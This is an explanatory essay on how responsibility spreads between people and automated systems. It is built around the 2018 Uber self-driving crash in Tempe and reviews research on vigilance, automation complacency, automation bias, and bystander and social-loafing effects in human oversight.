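# Responsibility diffusion in human-AI systems: who is accountable when nobody is paying attention

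## One fatal crash and the words needed to discuss it

Responsibility diffusion in human-AI systems is the spreading of responsibility for an outcome across the people who build, deploy and supervise an automated system, sometimes so widely that none of them seems responsible enough to answer for a harm. The problem arises mostly where a system is allowed to act by itself on the assumption that a person is watching. For example, a test driver sits at the wheel of a car that steers itself, a doctor reads scans that software has already marked, an official signs a decision that a model recommended, or a programmer leaves a software agent to run. Each of these people is an overseer, someone assigned to watch an automated system or review its outputs, and to intervene when it errs.

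People who oversee an AI system often stop paying attention, especially when it works well. If something then goes wrong, the overseer, the employer and the maker can each blame another. Psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have all studied parts of this problem, but they do not always mean the same thing by "responsible". Looking at a single crash, in which different parties bore different consequences, makes these meanings easier to distinguish.

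### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to monitor the road and the software and to take over in an emergency.

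The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) worked out the sequence of events from the car's sensor logs and cameras. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| about 6 | | Looks down toward the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
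| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicted path is either stationary or along the neighbouring lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle"; predicted path still clear of the car | Looking down |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around | Looking down |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; the software registers an emergency and withholds braking for one second | Looking down |
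| about 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The Tempe police estimated that Vasquez looked up half a second before the collision (Sperling, 2018, *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu*). By then she had no real chance of avoiding it. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software mishandled the data. Each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object with no known direction of travel. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only after consistently classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

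Uber's software also had a braking rule, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. When a hazard called for braking harder than a set limit (a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, with a second limit on how abruptly braking could build up), the software delayed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. The car did not alert the operator when this delay began. After the delay, the car braked if it could still prevent a collision within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually; the design did not allow hard braking merely to soften an impact. The design therefore relied most on the operator when a hazard required hard braking, yet it gave her no signal until a fifth of a second before the collision.

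The Volvo also had factory-built emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because the two systems' radars might interfere and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with that system active, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These results call for some caution because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom supported its findings.

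The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have prevented the death. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when Herzberg had just entered the left through lane, and a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped short of her. Overall, the NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice and respond. This estimate matters because if nobody could have reacted in time, where Vasquez was looking would hardly have affected the outcome.

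The backup driver was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. On an earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds continuously on the same stretch of road. Streaming records show that a television programme was playing on her account for the whole trip. What she was looking at remains in dispute, and the cabin camera did not capture the part of the console where she was looking. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's log is inconsistent with that. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later argued she was reading a staff messaging program on a work phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The NTSB concluded that she was looking at her personal phone. Whether she was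 reading work messages or watching a show could affect how harshly one judges her, but in either case her eyes were off the road.

### What Uber had arranged

Uber used to put two people in each test car. One watched the road, ready to take over, and the other logged events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 the company merged the two jobs. A new tablet had made logging simpler, and with one person per car Uber could run more cars. Vasquez had begun her training in the logging role and became a sole operator on October 25, less than five months before the crash. In the NTSB's view, the second person had also served as a backup observer whose presence reminded the first what the job was.

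Uber could also check on its operators through a camera facing into the cabin. Supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the footage, and the company described its spot-checks as infrequent and usually prompted by a report of misconduct. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks led Uber to identify 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. But checks prompted by reports depended on someone noticing the misconduct, and once each car had only one operator, the colleague best placed to notice phone use was gone. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at footage of Vasquez before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode with no reprimand, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

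The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and no adequate defence against automation complacency. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risk of failure warrants, usually after it has worked well for a long time. The agency traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's weak oversight of testing. In a separate statement, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg said Uber's management had also been complacent, deciding it could do without the second person because testing had gone smoothly.

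Some readers find this ranking incoherent, because the NTSB wrote that humans are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and then put a human's failure to monitor first on its list. The website Visual Expert argues that the conclusion contradicts the agency's own analysis. The objection is strong if "cause" means "fault", but under its own rules the NTSB does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. A predictable failure can still be the event without which the crash would not have happened. Outside the agency, the distinction between cause and fault gets lost. NHPR's account of the sentencing changed "probable cause" to "main cause" and included the finding among the arguments about who should bear the punishment.

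### Who answered for it

The civil matter was resolved first. Eleven days after the crash, Vanian (2018) reported in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family. The family's lawyer did not disclose the terms.

The criminal proceedings took more than five years. Tempe lies in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had earlier worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so the decision on charges went to neighbouring Yavapai County (Jones Day, 2019). Sheila Polk, the prosecutor there, found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part in a one-page letter that gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). This removed the conflict of interest, so she returned the case to Maricopa County, where prosecutors then focused on Vasquez. Polk recommended that an expert analyse the collision video to establish what Vasquez would or should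 have seen from the driver's seat.

Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide on September 15, 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* on the Arizona State Law Journal's website. Street safety advocates objected that the case held only her to account, and not the employer that paid her or the company that designed the vehicle (*Human Driver of 'Driverless' Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death*, Streetsblog USA, 2020). She faced up to eight years in prison if convicted, according to *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber's self-driving car* (newmobility.news, 2023).

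On July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, the offence of recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury. Her plea concerned the risk she created, and no jury decided whether she had criminally caused the death. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, and the felony could become a misdemeanour if she completed it. NHPR reported that the prosecutor said at the hearing that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee, saying, "It was not a question of if but when it was going to happen."

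### Responsibility, accountability and liability

A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. No court or agency settled who was morally responsible for the crash in Tempe, and the answer doesn't depend on a ruling. Vasquez is an obvious candidate, because she knew that Uber banned phones at the wheel and nobody made her look down. But whoever decided to withhold braking for a second without sounding an alert is also a candidate, and so is whoever decided that one person per car was enough. All of them may deserve some blame, or Vasquez may deserve less than her conviction suggests. She may be what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

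Accountability is the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It does not require a finding of guilt. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor ordered the suspension of Uber's automated testing in the state, a heavy consequence that required no verdict. Accountability can also be weak. The NTSB criticised the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), for offering no way to evaluate test vehicles. In a letter of December 11, the NTSB (2019) asked NHTSA to respond to its recommendations within 90 days, and NHTSA (2020) replied on March 6. The regulator had to answer to the NTSB, but the NTSB can only criticise and make recommendations and has no power to penalise it. Vasquez's accountability before the crash was weak for a different reason. Her supervisors had the power to dismiss her and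 footage that would have justified it, but they did not watch the footage.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. In Tempe, Uber settled the family's claim, and Vasquez alone bore a criminal penalty. We can't infer much about blame from either result. A settlement ends a claim without a court ruling on who was at fault, and a prosecutor may decline to charge a company for reasons that have little to do with whether its managers behaved well. Nobody outside Polk's office knows the reasons in this case. The Arizona Department of Transportation shows how far the three can diverge. The NTSB counted the department's weak oversight among the factors behind the death, yet twenty months later the state had not changed its testing requirements, and the criminal case did not involve the department.

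### Three ways of overseeing a machine

What an overseer can fairly answer for also depends on what the arrangement allowed them to do.

When a person must approve each action, the system does nothing until they agree. If they are absent, work stops, which is safe but expensive, so the typical failure is that the person approves without reading. When a person watches with the power to interrupt, the system acts unless they stop it. The car drives the same way whether the person in the seat is alert or watching television, so nobody can see the lapse until someone needs to intervene. When a person audits afterwards, they examine records of what the system or its overseers have already done. This is too late to prevent the harm they find, though it may prevent the next one.

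Vasquez worked under the second arrangement, watching with the power to interrupt. The cabin camera made the third possible, applied to the operators rather than the software, and regular audits of the footage might have caught her habit during the months she drove alone. When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that monitored operators in real time as well as recording them. If the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

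The problem arises when an organisation assigns a person to watch an automated system, the person is not attending, and harm follows. Who deserves blame, who has to explain themselves and to whom, and who must pay or bear a penalty? The problem is different if the overseer looked carefully but judged wrongly, or had no time to act however hard they looked. Inattention and lack of time are not always easy to tell apart. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably have responded instantly in Vasquez's position. Probably nobody could have from the moment she looked up, but the NTSB's two to four seconds apply to a person who had been watching the road all along, after 73 uneventful trips over the same route.

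## Why people stop watching a system that works

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied what happens to people who watch for long periods while little goes wrong, as Vasquez did in Tempe. They distinguish four problems, which are easy to confuse because one accident can involve all of them.

| Problem | What goes wrong | In a test car |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Detection of rare signals falls as time on watch lengthens | In the second hour, the operator misses a pedestrian she would have seen in the first ten minutes |
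| Automation complacency | The overseer checks too little after a long good run | She glances at the road only now and then, because the car has always coped |
| Automation bias | The overseer follows the system's recommendation, or its silence, in place of looking for evidence | She sees a shape ahead but assumes it is harmless, because the car has not reacted |
| Loss of situation awareness | The overseer no longer knows what the system is doing or what will happen next | She looks up at an alarm and needs several seconds to work out where the car is heading |

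A break may restore a tired person's attention, but it probably does little for someone who is rested and has concluded that the machine can be trusted.

### Rare signals and long watches

During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they had been on watch, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem for the Royal Air Force in 1943 (*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). In his clock test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

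*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviewed the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth had already found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is a problem for any employer whose main safeguard is an instruction to stay alert.

Researchers still disagree about what changes as people keep watching. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, the ability to tell a signal from the background, from the criterion, the amount of evidence a person wants before reporting a signal. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that watchers adopt a stricter criterion over time, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority.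 Thomson and colleagues later objected that this may be a statistical artefact. People in these experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly drop further, so when they become more cautious, only their correct detections fall, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

A simpler explanation is that people stop looking. Someone who looks away or daydreams reports nothing for a while, and in the data this is hard to distinguish from a mixture of caution and dulled perception. One reanalysis of a large data set attributed the apparent loss of sensitivity to such lapses. Klein and Feltmate still think loss of sensitivity shouldn't be dismissed altogether, and they expect several explanations to hold at once. In Vasquez's case, a lapse is the obvious explanation, since she was looking down.

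These findings come mostly from very dull tasks, and they don't all transfer to other tasks. When Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch, the decline was small or absent over several hours, although they still missed many signals.

### Losing track of the process

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, extended the question from radar screens to chemical plants and flight decks. She relied on other people's studies rather than an experiment of her own, but the paper anticipated much of what later researchers measured. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect abnormal conditions, but someone must then notice when the alarm fails, and an operator will not monitor automatic equipment effectively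 if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also argued that operators who only monitor a plant are poorly prepared to take over when they notice a fault. People who control a plant by hand keep a mental picture of what it has been doing, what they expect next, and what they plan to do about it. She observed that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build up this picture. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks it, and must act on minimal information if the fault is urgent. Researchers now call this loss of situation awareness, or the out-of-the-loop problem. Manual skills also fade without use, so the person taking over is out of practice when the process is behaving abnormally.

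Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. Uber's one-second braking delay left a person to handle a failure that developed about this fast.

Organisations often automate a decision because a machine makes it faster or better than the operator does, and then ask the operator to confirm that the machine is right. The operator can judge whether a result looks acceptable, but cannot check the reasoning at the machine's speed.

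### Complacency and competing tasks

The standard experiment on complacency is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), who described it as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri et al., 1992) appears to describe the same experiment. Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges for malfunctions and corrected them. When the software missed a malfunction, the participant was supposed to catch it.

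Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants, the software caught the same number in every block, either 14 (87.5 percent) or 9 (56.25 percent). For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block.

Both groups had been good at spotting malfunctions by hand, and they did not differ significantly in the first automated block. After the fourth block, people with variable automation were catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions the software missed, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. When the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring for the last two blocks, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

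Among those with constant automation, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two malfunctions per block or seven, so the variable group's advantage can't come simply from seeing more failures. The researchers' explanation is that people decide early how good a system is and stop revising that view if nothing changes. However, the subgroups were small, so a real difference between them could have gone undetected.

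When monitoring the gauges was the only task, detection was very efficient and reliability had no effect on it. This result is central to Parasuraman and Manzey's review of the field, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), which argues that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention. People withdraw attention from the automated task because it seems to need them least. Usually nothing bad follows, which encourages them to withdraw a little more. People may also reduce their effort for social reasons, as when they share a task with a robot.

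Parasuraman and Manzey extended the same account to automation bias, a term that Mosier and Skitka introduced in the 1990s for using an automated aid as a shortcut instead of searching for information oneself. A person may overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it, or follow the aid when it is wrong. Attention plays a part in both errors, since a person may skip the contrary evidence or look at it without taking it in. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that the effect in medicine is strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. Nobody is likely to revisit a case that was wrongly judged normal.

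Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

### When accepting everything looks sensible

Some of the behaviour described so far is less a human weakness than a rational response to a system that rarely fails, and signal detection theory makes it possible to calculate how much.

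Suppose a system's outputs are wrong with probability p. The overseer looks at each one and forms an impression of how suspicious it is. She should object when the evidence for an error is strong enough, and the theory gives the best threshold:

best threshold = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless objection / cost of a missed error)

The threshold is a likelihood ratio, the number of times more probable her impression must be if the output is wrong than if it is correct. (Strictly, each cost also includes the lost benefit of the right choice.) If the two costs are equal, p = 0.1 gives a threshold of 0.9/0.1, or 9. There are nine correct outputs for every wrong one, so the evidence has to favour an error by nine to one just to make the odds even. With p = 0.001, the threshold is 0.999/0.001, or 999.

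How this affects detection depends on how well she can tell good outputs from bad ones. The table assumes that wrong outputs look, on average, two standard deviations more suspicious than correct ones, with a normal distribution around each average.

| Error rate | Cost of a missed error, compared with a needless objection | Best threshold | Errors caught | Correct outputs challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
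| 0.1 | the same | 9 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 0.001 | the same | 999 | 0.7% | almost none |
| 0.1 | 100 times as high | 0.09 | 99% | 58% |
| 0.001 | 100 times as high | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |

If one output in a thousand is wrong, and missing an error is as bad as challenging a correct output, the ideal overseer catches fewer than one error in a hundred. She looks like someone who approves everything. If missing an error is 100 times as bad, she catches many more, but she still misses more than half, and she challenges about 36 correct outputs for each error she catches.

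The same arithmetic applies to whether the overseer checks at all. If a check takes one minute and always finds the error, she spends an average of ten minutes checking for each error she finds when the error rate is p = 0.1, and nearly 17 hours when p = 0.001.

People seem to adjust to how often signals appear. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies in which watchers at first overestimated how often signals would appear, then reported fewer as they learned the true rate. This learning may therefore explain part of the vigilance decrement, the decline in detections over time.

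*Attention and Complacency* (Moray and Inagaki, 2000) objects to research on complacency on the grounds that a missed failure doesn't prove a person was complacent. Someone with several things to watch cannot watch all of them all the time, and will miss some failures even if she divides her attention perfectly. To show complacency, researchers have to work out how often she should have checked, given the failure rate and the costs, and then show that she checked less often. The definition in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* similarly requires both monitoring below a normative rate and a resulting failure of performance.

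The objection has some force against the 1992 report, because the researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks. They also told them to supervise the automation, but a participant who gave it little attention was partly following instructions. Still, optimal checking can't easily explain the whole pattern. A rational checker would look more often at software that misses seven malfunctions in ten minutes than at software that misses two, but in the constant groups, people with the less reliable software were no better at catching the malfunctions it missed. I think it can be rational to check rarely, but people are not very good at judging how often to check.

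The right rate also depends on whose losses the formula includes. If an employer rewards speed, every needless objection counts against the reviewer, while a missed error may harm a stranger instead. Her threshold for objecting can then be sensible for her but far too high for everyone else. Whether she is to blame for the resulting lapse is a separate question.

### Doctors with a failing AI

A system's error rate can also change without anyone telling the overseer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people notice. They recruited 48 participants in Germany and describe them all as physicians, although the group consisted of 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced physicians.

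Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers told them that the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations by hand so that accuracy fell from 90 percent in the first ten recordings to 60, 50 and finally 0 percent. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as a sign that something was badly wrong.

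Half the participants saw the recommendation first. The other half had to listen and commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation, and could then revise. Designers call the second method cognitive forcing. They hope that people who have already thought about a case will use the advice to test their view rather than replace it.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Harder recordings do not explain the drop, because the first answers of the group that judged before seeing the advice stayed about equally accurate throughout. In the second, third and fourth blocks, people with the AI did better than the AI alone but worse than people working without the AI. This is consistent with earlier research. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of about 70 to 75 percent reliability, below which an aid may leave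 people worse off than having none. Even in the first block, when the AI was right nine times in ten, participants would have scored higher than 81 percent by accepting every recommendation.

Making participants judge first did not help. In the last block, those who had committed to an answer before seeing the recommendation scored 52 percent, against 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. Many of those who answered first had heard the recording correctly and written down the right answer, then changed it. They had examined the evidence, so this is closer to automation bias than to a failure of vigilance.

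Deferring to the AI was reasonable if the doctors believed it was right 96 percent of the time. Suppose a doctor working alone is right 80 percent of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The AI is right and the doctor wrong in 0.96 × 0.2 = 19.2 percent of all cases, while the doctor is right and the AI wrong in 0.04 × 0.8 = 3.2 percent. When they disagree, the AI is therefore six times as likely as the doctor to be right. The calculation fails only because the AI was no longer right 96 percent of the time.

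Few participants realised that the AI had become less reliable. Afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5 percent) mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 (37.5 percent) said they had noticed it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so each correct answer contradicted the AI. Participants contradicted it in nearly six cases out of ten, yet most did not conclude that it was broken, so catching single errors is evidently a different skill from recognising a failing system.

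In the group that answered first, participants became less confident in their unaided answers from block to block, although those answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the stated accuracy led people to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI.

The experiment has clear limits. The blocks always came in the same order, and the last one combined a total failure with mismatched images, so the researchers cannot separate the effects of the two. Nearly half the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. There were no patients and no other clinical information. A real malfunction might also be slower and subtler, and presumably harder to notice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can track results across many patients, are better placed to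 detect such drift than a doctor seeing one case at a time.

### Remedies aimed at attention

If people can't keep watching a system, one response is to monitor their attention. The cameras that Uber installed after the crash could detect a driver looking away from the road, but a driver can face forward while thinking about something else. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) examined whether eye movements reveal this kind of inattention in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*. Twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes, judging whether each of its changes followed a rule. The changes came 8 to 92 seconds apart.

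People responded more slowly after longer waits, by roughly a quarter of a second between the shortest and longest, but no less accurately. Before the slower responses, their eyes moved less, with fewer and longer fixations. As time on task increased, however, they blinked more often and for longer, and their fixations became shorter. So disengaging during a quiet spell and gradually losing alertness may be separate processes, which a camera could in principle tell apart.

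This is a long way from practical use. The researchers' best prediction from the eye data of whether a response would be fast or slow was right 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also excluded the changes people didn't respond to, about a tenth of the total by their count, which are the cases an employer would most want to predict. Reliability may also not be the only reason people stop watching. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) expected minds to wander more when automation was more reliable, but their study of 16 people, *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, found that mind wandering was independent of reliability.

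A second remedy is to plant errors. In airport X-ray screening, software inserts images of weapons into pictures of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports that Leigh Coney, a consultant, recommends something similar for banks that use AI agents. Banks would occasionally put errors into the AI's outputs, record who finds them and share the results anonymously. The article doesn't report any test of whether this works.

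The older research offers some support for planting errors. People detect signals more accurately when signals are frequent, and several studies in *Vigilance and Target Detection* found that people who trained with frequent signals still did better after signals became rare. Planting errors also provides the feedback that helped Mackworth's watchers. It raises the error rate the overseer experiences, which, under the threshold formula, lowers the amount of evidence she needs before objecting.

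Planting errors also leads overseers to challenge more correct outputs. In the table above, with missed errors weighted 100 times as heavily as false alarms, increasing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in ten raises detection from 44 to 99 percent. The share of correct outputs that the overseer challenges also rises, from under 2 percent to 58. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that artificially increasing the rate of computer failure would be a mistake because the operator would stop trusting the system. She cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. The organisation can remove planted errors before they do damage, but they would still make the overseer distrust the system.

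If organisations plant errors, the 1992 experiment suggests that they should vary the rate. Participants monitored automation better when its reliability changed than when it stayed constant, and when it was constant, frequent failures led to no better monitoring than rare ones. The task was watching gauges on a screen, so applying the result to planted errors is an extrapolation. Planting errors suits the review of documents or scans much better than driving, because nobody can safely stage a hazard on a public road.

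Coney also recommends rotation, which has a firmer basis for at least one of the four problems, the vigilance decrement. Breaks reduce it, and Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes reduced it greatly. Whether changing reviewers reduces complacency is less clear. Coney argues plausibly that outsiders lack the familiarity that leads to it, but a new reviewer who has heard that the system is 96 percent accurate may already trust it. Rotation can also worsen the loss of situation awareness. Bainbridge's plant operators needed up to half an hour to form a picture of the process before taking over, so a fresh overseer may be more alert than the one going off shift but know much less about what the system has been doing.

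## How responsibility thins out between people and machines

An employer who doubts that one person will stay alert can add a second. Uber's test cars carried two people until the autumn of 2017, and two radiologists often read the same mammogram. Employers also assign people to catch what a machine misses. In both cases, they assume that people work as carefully when they share a task as when they work alone.

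### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 an attacker stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York, and the *New York Times* reported that 38 witnesses had watched without calling the police. Commentators blamed apathy and city life. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses was one reason they did not act. Later research questioned the newspaper's account, but the experiment it prompted does not depend on its accuracy.

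Seventy-two students joined a discussion of college problems over an intercom, each alone in a small room. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and ask for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so a student could not find out what the other listeners were doing. The main comparison, with 52 students, varied how many people seemed to be listening.

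| Listeners, including the student | Reported the seizure before the victim's microphone cut off | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Darley and Latané explained the difference by diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less duty to act when others could. (In formal work, the same phrase means an outcome for which several agents are each responsible.) A lone listener knows that help must come from her, but when others are present, she shares the duty and the potential blame, and can assume that somebody has already gone for help.

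Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Students in the larger groups said they knew others were listening but that this didn't affect what they did. The table suggests that it did, so an overseer who sincerely reports feeling fully responsible may still be leaving part of the job to someone else.

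The victim cares less about any one listener than about whether somebody comes. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is:

1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

The calculated chance that at least one listener had tried to help by the time the victim's microphone cut off is 85 percent with one listener, 86 percent with two (1 − 0.38²) and 84 percent with five (1 − 0.69⁵). The extra people almost exactly made up for each person's greater reluctance, but not for the delay. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the seizure, a victim with one listener had about an even chance of having received help, while a victim with five listeners had no chance. An attentive operator in Tempe would have had only two to four seconds to react.

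Real bystanders help more often than this research is usually taken to suggest. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, examined surveillance footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of them, and each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10 percent. However, the study counted calming gestures as interventions, and some of the conflicts were only heated arguments. The bystanders could also see one another, unlike the students in the experiment. The footage is still more consistent with the experiment than the high intervention rate suggests, because most bystanders did nothing even though the victim usually got help. On average, about 16 were present and fewer than four intervened.

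Someone supervising a machine seldom has 15 other people nearby. If she leaves part of the watching to software that has already misread the hazard, the software has no chance of acting. She is also less ready to act herself, and there are no other people to make up for it.

### Whether a machine can be the other party

Diffusion concerns people's sense of duty to act. Social loafing is working less hard on a shared task than one would alone. In a group, for instance, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope. They loaf more when nobody can identify their contribution, when it duplicates someone else's, and when their partner is doing well. Automation complacency doesn't require a sense of shared work. A person can check a boiler too rarely just because it has never failed.

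An employer can't easily tell loafing from a mistaken belief about how often the boiler fails, because the overseer misses things in both cases. They need different remedies, though, because making each person's contribution visible should reduce loafing but won't correct the belief.

Loafing and diffusion of responsibility seem to require another agent, and it isn't obvious that a machine counts as one. People apply some social habits, such as politeness, to computers, and in one experiment a robot's presence changed people's performance much as a person's did. In a first test of loafing with robots, Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) had people fill gift bags alone, with a person or with a robot. Output did not differ, although those working with the robot tended to report the least effort.

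In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka had 80 students fly simulated flights containing 100 events that called for a button press. Half had an automated aid that announced events, and they knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right. On six events the aid stayed silent, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. Students with the aid still did better overall, handling about 89 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for those without it.

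Afterwards Skitka asked the first group whether the aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly missed more of the unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44 among 39 students) and more often followed the aid when the gauges contradicted it. A correlation can't show that handing over responsibility caused the errors. But overestimating the aid does not explain them well either, because on average the students believed it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent.

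### A robot inspects first

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people loaf when working with a robot. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except inside a small square that moved with the mouse, so the researchers could measure effort directly by recording how much of each board a person examined and for how long.

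About half the students worked alone. The rest received boards that an industrial robot arm had apparently already inspected, with red marks around the defects, and had to find anything it had missed and remove any wrong marks. They had watched the robot appear to photograph boards and could hear it working behind a partition, but the researchers had scripted its marks. Everyone inspected the same 320 images, which contained 96 defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, but it missed five defects in the last quarter.

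Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for students paired with the robot. Yet both groups uncovered about the same share of each image and took about the same time, which fell from roughly 19 seconds per image to 11. They also gave similar ratings of their effort, their performance and how responsible they felt for the task.

The usual measures, then, showed no loafing. Cymek and colleagues suggest that participants with the robot kept up the routine of searching but thought less about what they were looking at. This is plausible, since earlier studies found that pilots could look at a display without noticing that the aircraft was in the wrong mode. But the experiment is weak evidence for diffusion of responsibility, because participants with the robot looked for just as long as the others and said they felt just as responsible.

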